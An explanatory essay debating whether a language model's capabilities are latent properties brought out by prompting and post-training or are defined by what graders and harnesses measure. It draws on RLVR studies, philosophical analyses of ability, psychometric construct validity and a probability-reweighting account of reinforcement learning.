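# Language model capability: latent in the model, or defined by what graders can measure?

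## The two accounts and the terms they use

A language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software picks a token, adds it to the passage and repeats. Researchers credit these models with capabilities such as translating French, solving school mathematics or repairing software, usually based on test scores. Rewording the prompt or briefly training the model further can raise a score sharply, and people disagree about what the rise means. On the latent-capacity account, capability is a property of the model that prompts and training bring out. On the measurement account, capability, as the field uses the word, is whatever a given test can measure.

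### Models, training and tests

Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Given a question, the resulting base model may answer it or continue with more questions, because its training text includes documents such as exam papers. All later training is called post-training. It consists mainly of fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning, where the model makes attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

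The dispute centres on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on post-training open models, introduced the name. RLVR takes the reward from an automatic check, whereas earlier methods took it from a second network that predicted how people would rate an answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version, in which the check returns 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise.

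A grader is anything that turns a model's output into a score. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists string matching, software tests, other language models and human experts among the possible graders. An automatic grader that marks outputs as correct or incorrect is also called a verifier. The harness is the software around the model and the grader. It supplies the prompt template, the tools, the memory and the limits on length and attempts, and it finds the answer in the model's output.

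Software usually draws a model's tokens partly at random, so the model can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts, so pass@1 is the share it solves in a single attempt. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time therefore has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

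### One answer, two scores

Suppose a tester asks a base model for 19 times 3. The model works out the product correctly but writes it as "fifty-seven". The grader is a program that searches the output for 57 inside a typesetting command that draws a box around the final answer. It finds no box and returns 0. The developers then train the model briefly on a few hundred arithmetic problems with the same grader. Now the model writes 57 in a box and scores 1.

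The model multiplied correctly both times. It learned to present its answer differently, and on this test the presentation determines the whole mark.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, found the same thing in released models. Asked for a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "B) 5 m/s", while the version trained with RLVR ended with a boxed B. A grader that read only the box marked the first wrong and the second right. Over 500 questions from the science test ARC-Challenge, that grader measured a gain of 30.6 percentage points from training. A grader that also accepted answers stated outside the box measured a gain of 9.8 points on the same outputs. Pooling four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, Lyu estimated that 82% of the gain came from format.

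Lyu chose which public graders to apply to which tests, so the 82% figure does not correct any published score. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by another recipe, almost none of the gain came from format. The "fifty-seven" effect can therefore account for most of a result or almost none of it, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### The latent-capacity account

The weak form of this account is that a model can have an ability that a given test fails to show, and that prompts or light training often bring out such abilities. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, defend a careful version. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed at it were it to "try". They take the model to be the mathematical function that scores next tokens, and treat the sampling method and any inserted prompts as background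 conditions of the test. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) identifies a model's linguistic competence with the probabilities it gives to strings of text, and its performance with what it does when prompted. For the arithmetic example, this would mean ignoring the written reply and looking at how much probability the base model gives to "57" after "19 × 3 =".

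In the strong form, pretraining settles what a model can do and post-training only selects from it. One version is the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, comes close to this view. It compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which a team starts with a chassis and an engine and then gains most of its speed from aerodynamics and systems. But the essay rejects the word "superficial" and allows that post-training can teach new skills, though it argues that bringing out existing ones is far more efficient. Yue and colleagues go further about RLVR, concluding that reasoning abilities after such training "originate from and are bounded by the base model". They exempt distillation, which trains a model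 on the outputs of a stronger one.

*Beyond the high score* (2025) makes a different strong claim, that a capability is "an intrinsic property of a system" and should stay the same whatever mix of tasks the tester chooses. This claim leaves open whether pretraining or post-training produced the capability.

### The measurement account

The weak form of the measurement account holds that a score supports a claim about a model only through an argument that links the two, and that this argument must cover the grader and the harness. Jo and Wilson (2025) defend this view in *Position*, a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, by drawing on psychometrics, the science of testing people. They write that benchmark results are inferences, though they look like measurements, and that these inferences presuppose some theory of capability. Different theories lead to different conclusions from the same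 answers. For example, two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates under item response theory, which gives questions different weights. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that the missing argument would need a theory of the ability in question and test items that the theory ties to it.

Papers that take this approach differ in how far they treat the ability itself as real. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes to define a word like "reasoning" by its relations to other capabilities and to tests, without deciding whether anything in the model corresponds to it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across structured test conditions. On that definition, one missing box doesn't prove that the model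 lacks the capability, since a single failure may come from the program that reads the answer.

In its strong form, the view that graders define capability holds that being capable is nothing more than scoring well under a stated grader and harness. People act on this view more often than they argue for it. Jo and Wilson observe that nearly all current evaluations equate capability with average performance on the benchmark's questions. For some purposes little is lost by this, since an engineer choosing a model for one deployment needs to know how well it scores there. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, profile models inside particular business applications and refuse to compare values from different contexts. Their results support that choice, because the same configuration change raised accuracy at classifying users' requests by 4.6 points in one deployment,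 lowered it by 3.4 in another and had no effect in a third.

Most people who read scores want more than this. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, whatever it scores on one mathematical benchmark. They need tests with construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. A defender of the strong form can reply that "multiplies and boxes" and "multiplies in words" are two different capabilities. The reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up the reason for testing, which is to learn something that applies outside the test.

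### Origin and reading

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The question of origin is whether the model could already produce the behaviour before the training, and the question of reading is whether the score reflects a property of the model or a rule of the grader. Yue and colleagues answer the first question and Lyu answers the second, but answering one does not settle the other.

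Li and Liu (2026) address the origin question in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* by asking what the base model can produce in practice within a finite budget. They call this set of behaviours the model's accessible support. The limit is needed because almost any string has some tiny probability under a language model, so a base model could almost always produce a given behaviour eventually. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviour inside the set more frequent, and capability creation if it enlarges the set.

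The boxed 57 is an example of elicitation. The base model could already multiply, and it could surely have produced a box sometimes, so the rise in its score reflects the grader's rule.

A score can also measure a real property of the model when the behaviour is not new. Suppose the base model gets a harder multiplication problem right one time in ten, and after RLVR it does so nine times in ten, with a human reading every answer in full. The model could already solve the problem before RLVR, but it has become more reliable, and reliability is a property of the model that matters to anyone who uses it.

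The clearest candidates for a new ability with a score that tracks it come from training on material the base model lacked. Even Yue and colleagues accept that distillation can add such an ability. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that RLVR can too. They trained models on single operations in four synthetic algebraic systems, designed to be absent from pretraining text, and then tested them on unseen problems of two to five operations. Their explanation is that success rates multiply across steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time before training can already do every step sometimes, but it completes five in a row with probability 0.3^5, about 0.24%, which puts the full solution out of practical reach. If training raises the rate to 70% per step, the probability rises to 17%.

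How new that is depends on how many attempts are allowed. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if the model fails all 128 attempts. By the pass@k formula, a model with a 0.24% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would succeed at least once within 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time. Someone who allowed more attempts could call the same gain elicitation. Their grader also checks the final boxed output, so part of a base model's failure could in principle be of the "fifty-seven" kind.

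The remaining combination is a new behaviour whose score reflects only the grader. For example, a grader might accept the answer 57 only in an invented numeral system that appears nowhere in the pretraining text. The base model would not produce a correct reply in any feasible number of attempts. Teaching it the numerals would raise its score from 0 to 1 without changing its ability to multiply.

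Real training runs mix these cases. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) compared a reward for correct answers with a format reward, given for any answer the verifier could parse, right or wrong. The format reward alone improved results, and the correctness reward added a further nontrivial gain when the training example was suitable.

The two questions also affect each other. The standard test of whether a behaviour was available is to sample the base model many times and have a grader count the successes. A base model that writes "fifty-seven" a thousand times has a pass@1000 of zero under the box-only rule. Anyone who trusts that score will conclude that the training created the ability to multiply. Li and Liu therefore treat reachability as relative to the evaluation signal, as well as to the model, sampling method and budget.

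### From prompts to automatic graders

The debate began over what the examples in a prompt do. Before GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, researchers usually fine-tuned a model for each task. GPT-3 did well on many tasks when given only a few solved examples in the prompt, and the common explanation was that it learned the task from them as it read the prompt. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, proposed instead that the examples help the model locate a task it has already learned. Their evidence came from French-to-English translation. A simple prompt that named the two languages, each followed by a colon, and gave no examples scored 33.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. OpenAI had reported 22.4 without examples, and its format with ten examples scored 27.9 when Reynolds and McDonell reran it. On a smaller version of GPT-3,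 the simple prompt scored 23.5, lower than the 25.1 with ten examples.

That is one task, but the argument is persuasive because nobody learns French from ten sentences. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, a deployed model's weights stay fixed while it generates text, so whatever a prompt brings out must come from the weights or from the prompt itself. Later successes with prompts that ask for step-by-step working also fit the latent-capacity account, which became a natural way to talk about capability.

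From 2024, training was changing the weights again, now guided by graders' scores. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made large gains in mathematics and programming, which Yue and colleagues attribute mainly to large-scale RLVR. The kind of program that had been used to score finished models was now used to train them, so a model could learn a grader's conventions along with the mathematics, even if nobody intended it. According to Yue and colleagues, the SimpleRL-Zoo models, which make up most of Lyu's pooled pairs, were rewarded only for correctness, not separately for format. They still learned to put their answers in the box, probably because a check that finds the answer by its position also rewards the position. Whether such training adds any reasoning ability is now the subject of a dispute over pass@k.

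### Low scores and inability

Psychologists have long separated competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on one occasion. The distinction matters most in practice when someone infers from a low score that a model cannot do something, such as help with an attack. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the wording, and notes that a base model unable to answer in the required format may still show the competence in its probabilities. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), researchers on language models use the distinction almost only to question good scores, and seldom doubt that a bad score shows a lack of competence.

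Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. One grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", some tasks were ambiguous, and others were impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after repairs and a switch to a less restrictive harness. Anthropic does not report how much each change contributed, so the rise cannot be attributed to grading alone. It advises that when a frontier model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the task is most likely broken. Wang and colleagues take zero successes in 128 attempts to mean that the model cannot do the task. That inference is safer for their tasks, which are synthetic and have definite answers, than for a benchmark assembled by hand.

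Under both accounts, a low score alone doesn't show that a model is unable to do a task, but the tester's next step differs. If capacities are latent, the tester should try better prompts, more attempts and some light training before reporting a limit, because an outsider with access to the weights could do the same. If capability belongs to the model and its test setup together, the tester should find out which harness people will actually use and report the result for that one.

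## What it means to say that a model can do something

A tester who keeps changing the prompt until the model succeeds needs to know whether the success shows an ability, because the new prompt may have given the answer away or the model may have been lucky. Harding and Sharadin try to specify exactly when a success does show an ability. They treat the ability as something the model has whether or not a particular test reveals it. A rival tradition, dating back to the early intelligence tests, defines an ability by the test itself.

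### From an ability to a test

Harding and Sharadin start from sentences of the form "this model is able to X". They borrow from philosophical work on human abilities but don't assume that a model is an agent, since people also say that a detector can detect a particle. To test such a sentence, someone has to decide what counts as doing X. This decision, called the operationalisation, fixes a set of queries, which are occasions for doing X, and a success condition for each. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Each vase is a query, and Kevin succeeds if his verdict matches what the tester already knows. For adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair such as (23, 34), and the model succeeds if it outputs the sum.

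A model takes text as input, so a prompting strategy has to turn a pair of numbers into text, such as the question "What is 23 + 34?". Formally, a prompting strategy is any function from queries to inputs, so it can also add hints. The prompting strategy is one of the background conditions, along with the program that cuts text into tokens and the rule for picking the next token. For Kevin, the background conditions include the light in the room and how long he may look at each vase.

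Harding and Sharadin admit that the line between the model and its background conditions is largely a convention. They suggest whatever stays fixed across all evaluations can count as part of the model. The choice affects which ability claims are true. If a company puts a perfect content filter around a model, the product cannot produce hate speech, even if the model inside it can. They say the model keeps its general ability and lacks only the ability specific to that deployment.

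A benchmark is one operationalisation of an ability, made into a dataset and a scoring rule. It cannot define the ability, because most abilities people want to know about have no benchmark, and benchmark situations differ from those in which people use the model. Someone who tests Kevin only on Yuan dynasty vases can learn how well he spots Ming forgeries only if the two kinds of vase are similar enough.

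### Success by coincidence

An ability requires reliable success over a range of queries. If Kevin sees one vase and judges it correctly, he may have guessed. Harding and Sharadin illustrate the problem with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and draws every token at random from its vocabulary, with equal chances. UNIFORM might give any answer that a real language model gives. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and "57" is one of them, UNIFORM has an 86% chance of answering 23 + 34 with "57" at least once in 100,000 attempts, but that would not show that it can add.

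Requiring reliable success under whatever conditions the tester chooses, however, would be too strict. If someone dims the lights and Kevin starts making mistakes, his performance gets worse but his competence stays the same. A model's scores likewise change with the prompt, the sampling rule and even how software splits the text into tokens, and Harding and Sharadin hold that its competence can stay constant through these changes. Together, the two requirements give what they call the orthodox view, which they think most practitioners hold: a model is able to X if there are some background conditions under which it reliably does X.

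They reject this view because success can be reliable and still coincidental. Kevin may have memorised every vase in the test with its label, or he may be sorting the vases by wear when the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. One of their real cases is BERT, a language model from 2018 that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its scores fell when researchers wrote examples where those rules fail.

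Their simplest case is the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?". The model outputs 57, which is correct, without adding anything. This prompt alone does not refute the orthodox view, since 57 is the right answer for only 38 of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, too few to be reliable. But a prompting strategy may be any function of the query, including one that writes the correct sum into each prompt ("Whatever I ask, output 58. What is 24 + 34?"). That strategy would work for every pair with any model that follows instructions, so the orthodox view would credit a model that only copies with the ability to add.

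### The conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin repair the view by adding a condition. They say a model is able to X if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X across queries when aiming at X is the best explanation of that output. In such cases they say the model "tries" to X, and by this they mean only that aiming at X best explains the output. A model that copies 57 from its prompt isn't trying to add, so its correct answer isn't evidence of whether it can add.

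A good explanation predicts what would have happened if things had been different, so one proposed test is to change the input and see whether the output changes. The output counts as aimed at X if it changes when the input changes in a way that matters for X, and stays the same when the change doesn't matter for X. For addition, changing 23 to 24 matters, but writing "plus" instead of "+" does not.

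| Prompt | 23 becomes 24 | "+" becomes "plus" | Is the output aimed at adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | Output changes to 58 | Output stays at 57 | Yes |
| Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34? | Output stays at 57 | Output stays at 57 | No, because it ignores the numbers |
| Whatever I ask, output a random number between 50 and 60. What is 23 + 34? | Output usually changes | Output usually changes | No, because it varies even when the sum doesn't |

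The tester has to change the number in the question and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the tester reran the prompting strategy on the new pair and it wrote the new sum into the instruction, the copying model would output 58 and appear to be adding.

An output can count as an attempt and still be wrong, and the analysis depends on that. To evaluate a model, the tester runs many queries under several sets of background conditions and uses a criterion fixed in advance to discard every output that was not an attempt. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs under some set of those conditions, it has the ability. Harding and Sharadin would trust the verdict less if fewer outputs remained.

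The analysis splits a score into two factors: how often the model tries and how often it succeeds when it tries. Suppose a base model tries to answer 40% of a set of arithmetic questions, gets 75% of those right and never gets one right without trying. It scores 30%. If post-training makes it try every time but doesn't change how often it succeeds when it tries, it will score 75%.

Harding and Sharadin sort several familiar methods in this way. They suggest that solved examples in the prompt get the model to try the intended task, while asking for step-by-step working makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. They infer that reinforcement learning from human preferences mostly reduces how often a model tries to do harmful things, because the change to the weights is small and further fine-tuning or a suitable prompt easily undoes it.

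They identify a model by its weights and architecture, so strictly speaking, fine-tuning produces a new model. But if a model can be trained to do X with very little computation, they count this as indirect evidence that the original model could already do X. They suggest that the amount of computation needed could measure how hard the ability was to elicit. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) has since adopted their definition and the distinction between competence and performance in a scheme for describing evaluations.

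### Where the analysis runs out

Harding and Sharadin concede that their test uses only behavioural evidence, so it cannot separate two abilities that would produce the same outputs under all conditions, such as understanding a sentence and tracking which words tend to occur together. The test is also coarse. In translation, for example, almost any change to the text matters for the task, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. Nor does any amount of behavioural evidence fully settle which explanation is best. They expect that in some cases researchers will have to inspect the model's internal states and intervene on them.

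Systematic errors cause a further problem. A model might add each column of digits correctly but drop the carry, giving 57 for 23 + 34 and 51 for 27 + 34. Its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording, so by the input test it is trying to add and often failing. But "adding columns without carrying" predicts all its outputs, including the wrong ones. If that is the best explanation, the model never tries to add, and the tester should discard all its answers. The tester can avoid crediting it with addition either way, but whether its wrong answers are failed additions depends on how finely the tester describes the task.

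They also discuss a model trained so well that it never tries to produce hate speech under any prompt. Most people would say that the training had removed the ability, but it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They therefore add a condition from the philosophy of action: a model has an ability only if some action that would succeed if tried is practically available to it. For a text model, they measure practical availability by the probability the model assigns to the relevant outputs. This is close to the idea of accessible support and has the same difficulty, because someone has to choose how small a probability still counts.

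### Whether base models attempt the task

Most comparisons in this debate set a trained model against its base model, and they usually count the base model's wrong answers as failures. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) argues that this may be a mistake. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting plausible text, and plausible text often contains deliberate errors. A textbook may print a question, give the answer C and then explain why students who choose C have misunderstood. A base model that continues a question in this way has done what pretraining rewards, but a grader that checks only the letter will mark it wrong. The paper identifies passages of deliberately faulty reasoning in the pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, an open model, including a common mistake in applying supply and demand.

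To show how correct conclusions might arise without any aim at correctness, they combined two mechanisms that earlier researchers had found inside language models. One picks out the name that a passage has mentioned only once, and the other repeats whatever followed a word the last time it appeared. Given the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,", the mechanisms produce "Sam made dinner", a valid conclusion. If the second sentence is "Sam made dinner" instead, they produce "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow.

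Chan and colleagues then tested 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They built 7,600 prompts of the valid form from 20 pairs of names and 380 pairs of actions, and made a matching invalid prompt for each. Most models completed a large share of both kinds exactly as the two mechanisms predict. One small model, Gemma 3 1B, often gave the predicted conclusion to the valid prompts but seldom to the invalid ones. The researchers did not conclude that it had spotted the fallacy, because models that departed from the pattern tended to give answers close to the predicted one, such as the right action in the wrong tense.

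The experiment is decent evidence, by the test of relevant changes, that most of these models were not aiming at validity on these prompts. Swapping the second premise changes what follows logically, but the outputs tracked the word pattern. However, the experiment covers only one pair of argument forms, and the prompts neither ask for a valid conclusion nor offer "nothing follows" as a reply. The researchers ran no instruction-trained models, so the data don't show whether post-training changes the pattern. A student who sincerely committed the fallacy would also write "Ann had lunch". Chan and colleagues answer that calling the output a fallacy assumes the model was aiming at validity. That is fair, but it means their argument rests mainly on the pretraining objective and only partly on the experiment.

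The objective of predicting text doesn't by itself settle whether a model can add. In text where most sums are correct, 57 is the most plausible continuation of "23 + 34 =". A model that predicts such continuations well for sums it hasn't seen must have some procedure that tracks the sum, and this is an ability even if it is a by-product of training. A tester can examine whether a given base model has such a procedure by changing the numbers.

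Chan and colleagues are right to warn about failures. If nobody knows how often the base model tried, its low score is weak evidence of what it could have done, and the improvement after post-training combines better reasoning with a greater tendency to answer the question. They accept that base-model scores help developers track progress, since these often correlate with scores after post-training, and that steering a base model towards the task can control for the problem. In theory, solved examples in the prompt can do this, but the model may learn from them only to imitate the format of the answers.

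### Defining an ability by its test

All of this assumes that an ability exists independently of the test. The psychologist Edwin Boring started from the tests instead in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923). People disagreed about what intelligence was, but they had tests with fairly stable results, so he proposed to define measurable intelligence as success on those tests, or "what the tests test". Four years later, the physicist Percy Bridgman generalized the idea in *The Logic of Modern Physics*. He held that a concept means no more than the operations people use to measure it. On this view, called operationalism, length measured with a rod and length measured with light are strictly two concepts, even if the numbers agree. The strong measurement account applies operationalism to language models.

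Boring's own view was milder. He offered the definition as a starting point "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition", and he began to extend it in the same article. Separate tests of arithmetic or verbal relations correlated only moderately with one another, while whole batteries of tests correlated more strongly. He explained this by a common factor that enters into many special abilities, and compared it to power, which people can observe only when it drives some machine. Nobody can test the common factor by itself, because every test also requires some special skill. Similarly, a language model can show an ability only through some prompt and some form of answer.

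*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out how to reason about a construct, a quality that no single measurement defines. Suppose a test correlates with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. A psychologist who claims only that the two are correlated needs no further evidence. But if the psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, there are other possible explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. The psychologist then needs more evidence, such as whether test scores also track friends' ratings of tenseness and whether they are unrelated to social class and career aims. Establishing construct validity means collecting such evidence until one explanation fits the pattern better than the others.

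Cronbach and Meehl describe how a test can come to correct the standard first used to check it, which bears directly on graders. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with what they felt. They then found that different observers read the thermometer alike and that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Later, a physical theory explained why mercury expands with heat. By then, people could use the thermometer to correct their sense of touch. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale was likewise accepted because it tended to agree with teachers' judgments. Decades later, when a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists asked what had distorted the teachers' view.

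Statistical models of test results usually contain a latent variable, an unobserved quantity inferred from the answers. An operationalist can treat it as a convenient summary of the data. A realist takes it to exist independently of the test and to cause the answers. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued for the realist reading in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003). They reasoned that in these models different sets of questions can measure the same variable and an estimate of it can be wrong, and that neither makes sense if the variable is just a summary of one set of answers.

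Realism could also be more useful to people who test AI systems. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) recommends inferring capabilities that don't depend on the mix of test questions, because such capabilities would predict success on new questions. To do this, it proposes describing each task by its measurable demands. This research programme depends on high construct validity, which is hard to achieve for general-purpose models.

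### The theory behind a score

Jo and Wilson apply this tradition to language models by stating the theories of capability that evaluators rely on but usually leave unstated. Averaging the marks corresponds to classical test theory, which treats each observed score φ as a true score θ plus random error ε, or φ = θ + ε. The theory assumes that the error averages to zero and is unrelated to ability, so the average mark estimates capability.

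Item response theory gives each question a difficulty b and a weight a, and sets the probability that a model with ability θ answers correctly to σ(aθ − b), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Correct answers to hard questions can therefore raise the estimate of θ more than the same number of correct answers to easy ones.

Another family, cognitive diagnostic models, replaces the single ability with a list of skills. The question 3 + 4 − 1 needs both addition and subtraction, and in one version of the theory a person must have both to be expected to answer correctly. The model also includes the probability that someone with all the skills gets the question wrong (a "slip") and the probability that someone without them gets it right (a "guess"). Slips and guesses are statistical counterparts of the two problems that concern Harding and Sharadin, performance that falls short of competence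 and success by coincidence.

All these theories come from the study of people, and they treat errors as random once ability is taken into account. Jo and Wilson argue that language models break this assumption, because wording, sampling settings and surrounding text shift scores in systematic ways. They write the observed score as

φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε,

where s is the effect of the wording x, r that of the sampling settings h and g that of the context c. More questions from the same source won't average these terms away. The open-ended list has room for the grader too: one that reads only boxed answers would lower the score of every model that tends not to use boxes.

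The main experiment tested seven small instruction-trained models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on eight tasks such as choosing a rhyme or detecting sarcasm. For each question, it compared results from 20 sampled rewordings with results from 20 attempts at the original wording. The original wording gave accuracies up to 15 percentage points above or below the average over rewordings, and the direction varied with the model and the task. In the rhyming task, the original wording understated the accuracy of one Llama model and overstated that of a Qwen and a Gemma model.

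Rewording also changed some rankings. On questions about causation, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model scored higher than the 4-billion-parameter one with the original wording but lower across the rewordings. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the gaps were mostly between 0 and 8 points on recommending films and somewhat larger on graduate-level science questions.

Jo and Wilson then estimated capability under four theories. Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But under item response theory, one Qwen model with the same accuracy on two tasks had a lower estimated ability on sarcasm, because the sarcasm questions were easier. The estimates from two skill-based theories differed more. Under one, poor film recommendations could only be explained by weak social reasoning. The other included world knowledge as an additional skill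 that could explain the same errors, so its estimates of the models' social reasoning were much higher.

The wording experiment is the stronger result. It shows that a published accuracy can be far off even as an estimate of average accuracy. The disagreement over social reasoning depends on a map of skills that the researchers drew themselves as a demonstration. It proves that the same answers can support different statements about a model's social reasoning, which is the point they need, but it doesn't show how often established benchmarks mislead in this way.

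Jo and Wilson consider the reply that a benchmark is only an engineering tool and needs no theory as long as it helps developers make better systems. They don't object to that use, but they ask evaluators to state the assumptions because people later quote the scores as evidence of progress or safety.

Researchers also disagree about whether to judge a capability by a model's average performance or its best, and better data wouldn't settle this. Jo and Wilson define a model's capability on a question as its expected performance over natural ways of wording it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring capabilities between models, likewise counts a capability as present only if the average over queries and prompts is clearly above a baseline and survives small rewordings. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs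 training to acquire it. Harding and Sharadin look for the conditions under which the model does best. If a model adds correctly 95% of the time under one unusual prompt and 40% of the time on average, they would say that it can add, while an evaluator who averages would report 40%. The average is useful for predicting what ordinary users will experience, while the best case is more relevant to someone worried about a determined user who will search for the right prompt.

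### An objection to each account

The latent-capacity account looks for the best conditions, which invites the objection that it makes capability trivial, since with enough help almost any model can do almost anything. Harding and Sharadin reply that their conditional rules out prompts that supply the answer, because a model that repeats the prompt isn't trying to do the task. This reply works for the prompt that contains the sum, but less well for a prompt that teaches the task. Suppose a prompt fully explains an invented numeral system and the model then adds correctly in it. The answers change with the numbers and not with the wording, so they pass the test, although much of what the model needed came from the prompt.

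One remedy is to report how much help the model received along with its result. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that take images as well as text, does this for tasks that depend on simpler ones. It defines "natural capability" as the probability of success with nothing supplied and "intrinsic capability" as the probability of success when the tester supplies correct answers to the simpler tasks. It adds a measure for the case where the supplied answers are false. On a problem such as (23 + 34) × 2, a model might fail alone but succeed when told that the bracket equals 57, which would show that its weakness is in the addition. Limiting how much information a prompt may carry would serve the same purpose more generally. With either remedy, "the model can do X" becomes "the model can do X with this much help". One successful prompt would no longer settle whether the model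 can do X, but the statement would still be a substantive claim about the model.

The pure measurement account has trouble with faulty graders, because it implies that the box-only grader makes no mistake when it rejects "fifty-seven". An operationalist can call a grader faulty when it breaks its own stated rule, but the box-only grader follows its rule. The better reply is that graders differ in usefulness. One that accepts the number in any form will probably predict more accurately whether the model can help with a shopping bill, and a tester can prefer it for that reason without claiming that it better measures a hidden ability.

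That reply explains why people replace graders, but anyone who gives it accepts most of the opposing view. Testers who judge graders by how well each predicts the model's behaviour elsewhere are treating them as better and worse measures of one thing, as physicists did with touch and the thermometer. Harding and Sharadin attribute GPT-4's apparent decline at a coding task between two updates to a success condition that broke when the model began to format its code differently. Someone who holds the pure version, in which the grader defines the capability, has to say that GPT-4 really did become worse at coding, which is a strange way to describe a change in formatting.

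## How much post-training adds, measured in probability and in information

A base model may solve a problem one time in ten or one time in a billion, so the question of whether it could solve the problem before post-training often has no yes-or-no answer. Two formalisms use quantities instead. One compares the probabilities a model gives its answers before and after post-training. The other measures how much information someone has to add to a base model for it to reach a given score.

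### Reinforcement learning as reweighting

During reinforcement learning, developers often penalise a model for moving away from the model it started as. Li and Liu use this set-up to work out what such training would do if it succeeded perfectly. For a given question, let p₀(y) be the base model's probability of writing answer y, q(y) the trained model's probability and R(y) the reward. Training looks for the q that maximises

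E_q[R(y)] − β KL(q ‖ p₀).

The first term is the average reward. KL(q ‖ p₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(q(y)/p₀(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every answer and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets the weight of this penalty.

At the best q, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total, so the gain from adding probability must be the same for every answer. That gain is the derivative of the objective with respect to q(y), which is R(y) − β[ln(q(y)/p₀(y)) + 1]. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for q(y) gives

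q(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, ideal training multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, and then rescales.

Suppose correct answers have a combined probability of 0.001 under the base model and earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and β is 0.1. The factor for correct answers is exp(10), about 22,026, so their weight rises to 22.03 while the weight of the wrong answers stays at 0.999. Correct answers end up with 22.03/23.03 of the total, or about 96%. The result depends heavily on β:

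| Base probability of a correct answer | After training, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 23% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.27% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| exactly 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Post-training can therefore turn an answer that the base model almost never gives into its usual answer. Li and Liu warn against treating such a jump as proof of a new ability. An answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero.

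The formula doesn't distinguish ability from presentation. One base model might multiply well but put a correct answer in a box only once in 1,000 attempts. Another might always use the box but multiply correctly only once in 1,000 attempts. If the grader accepts only boxed answers, both models score 0.1% before training, and with β at 0.1 both would score 96% after it.

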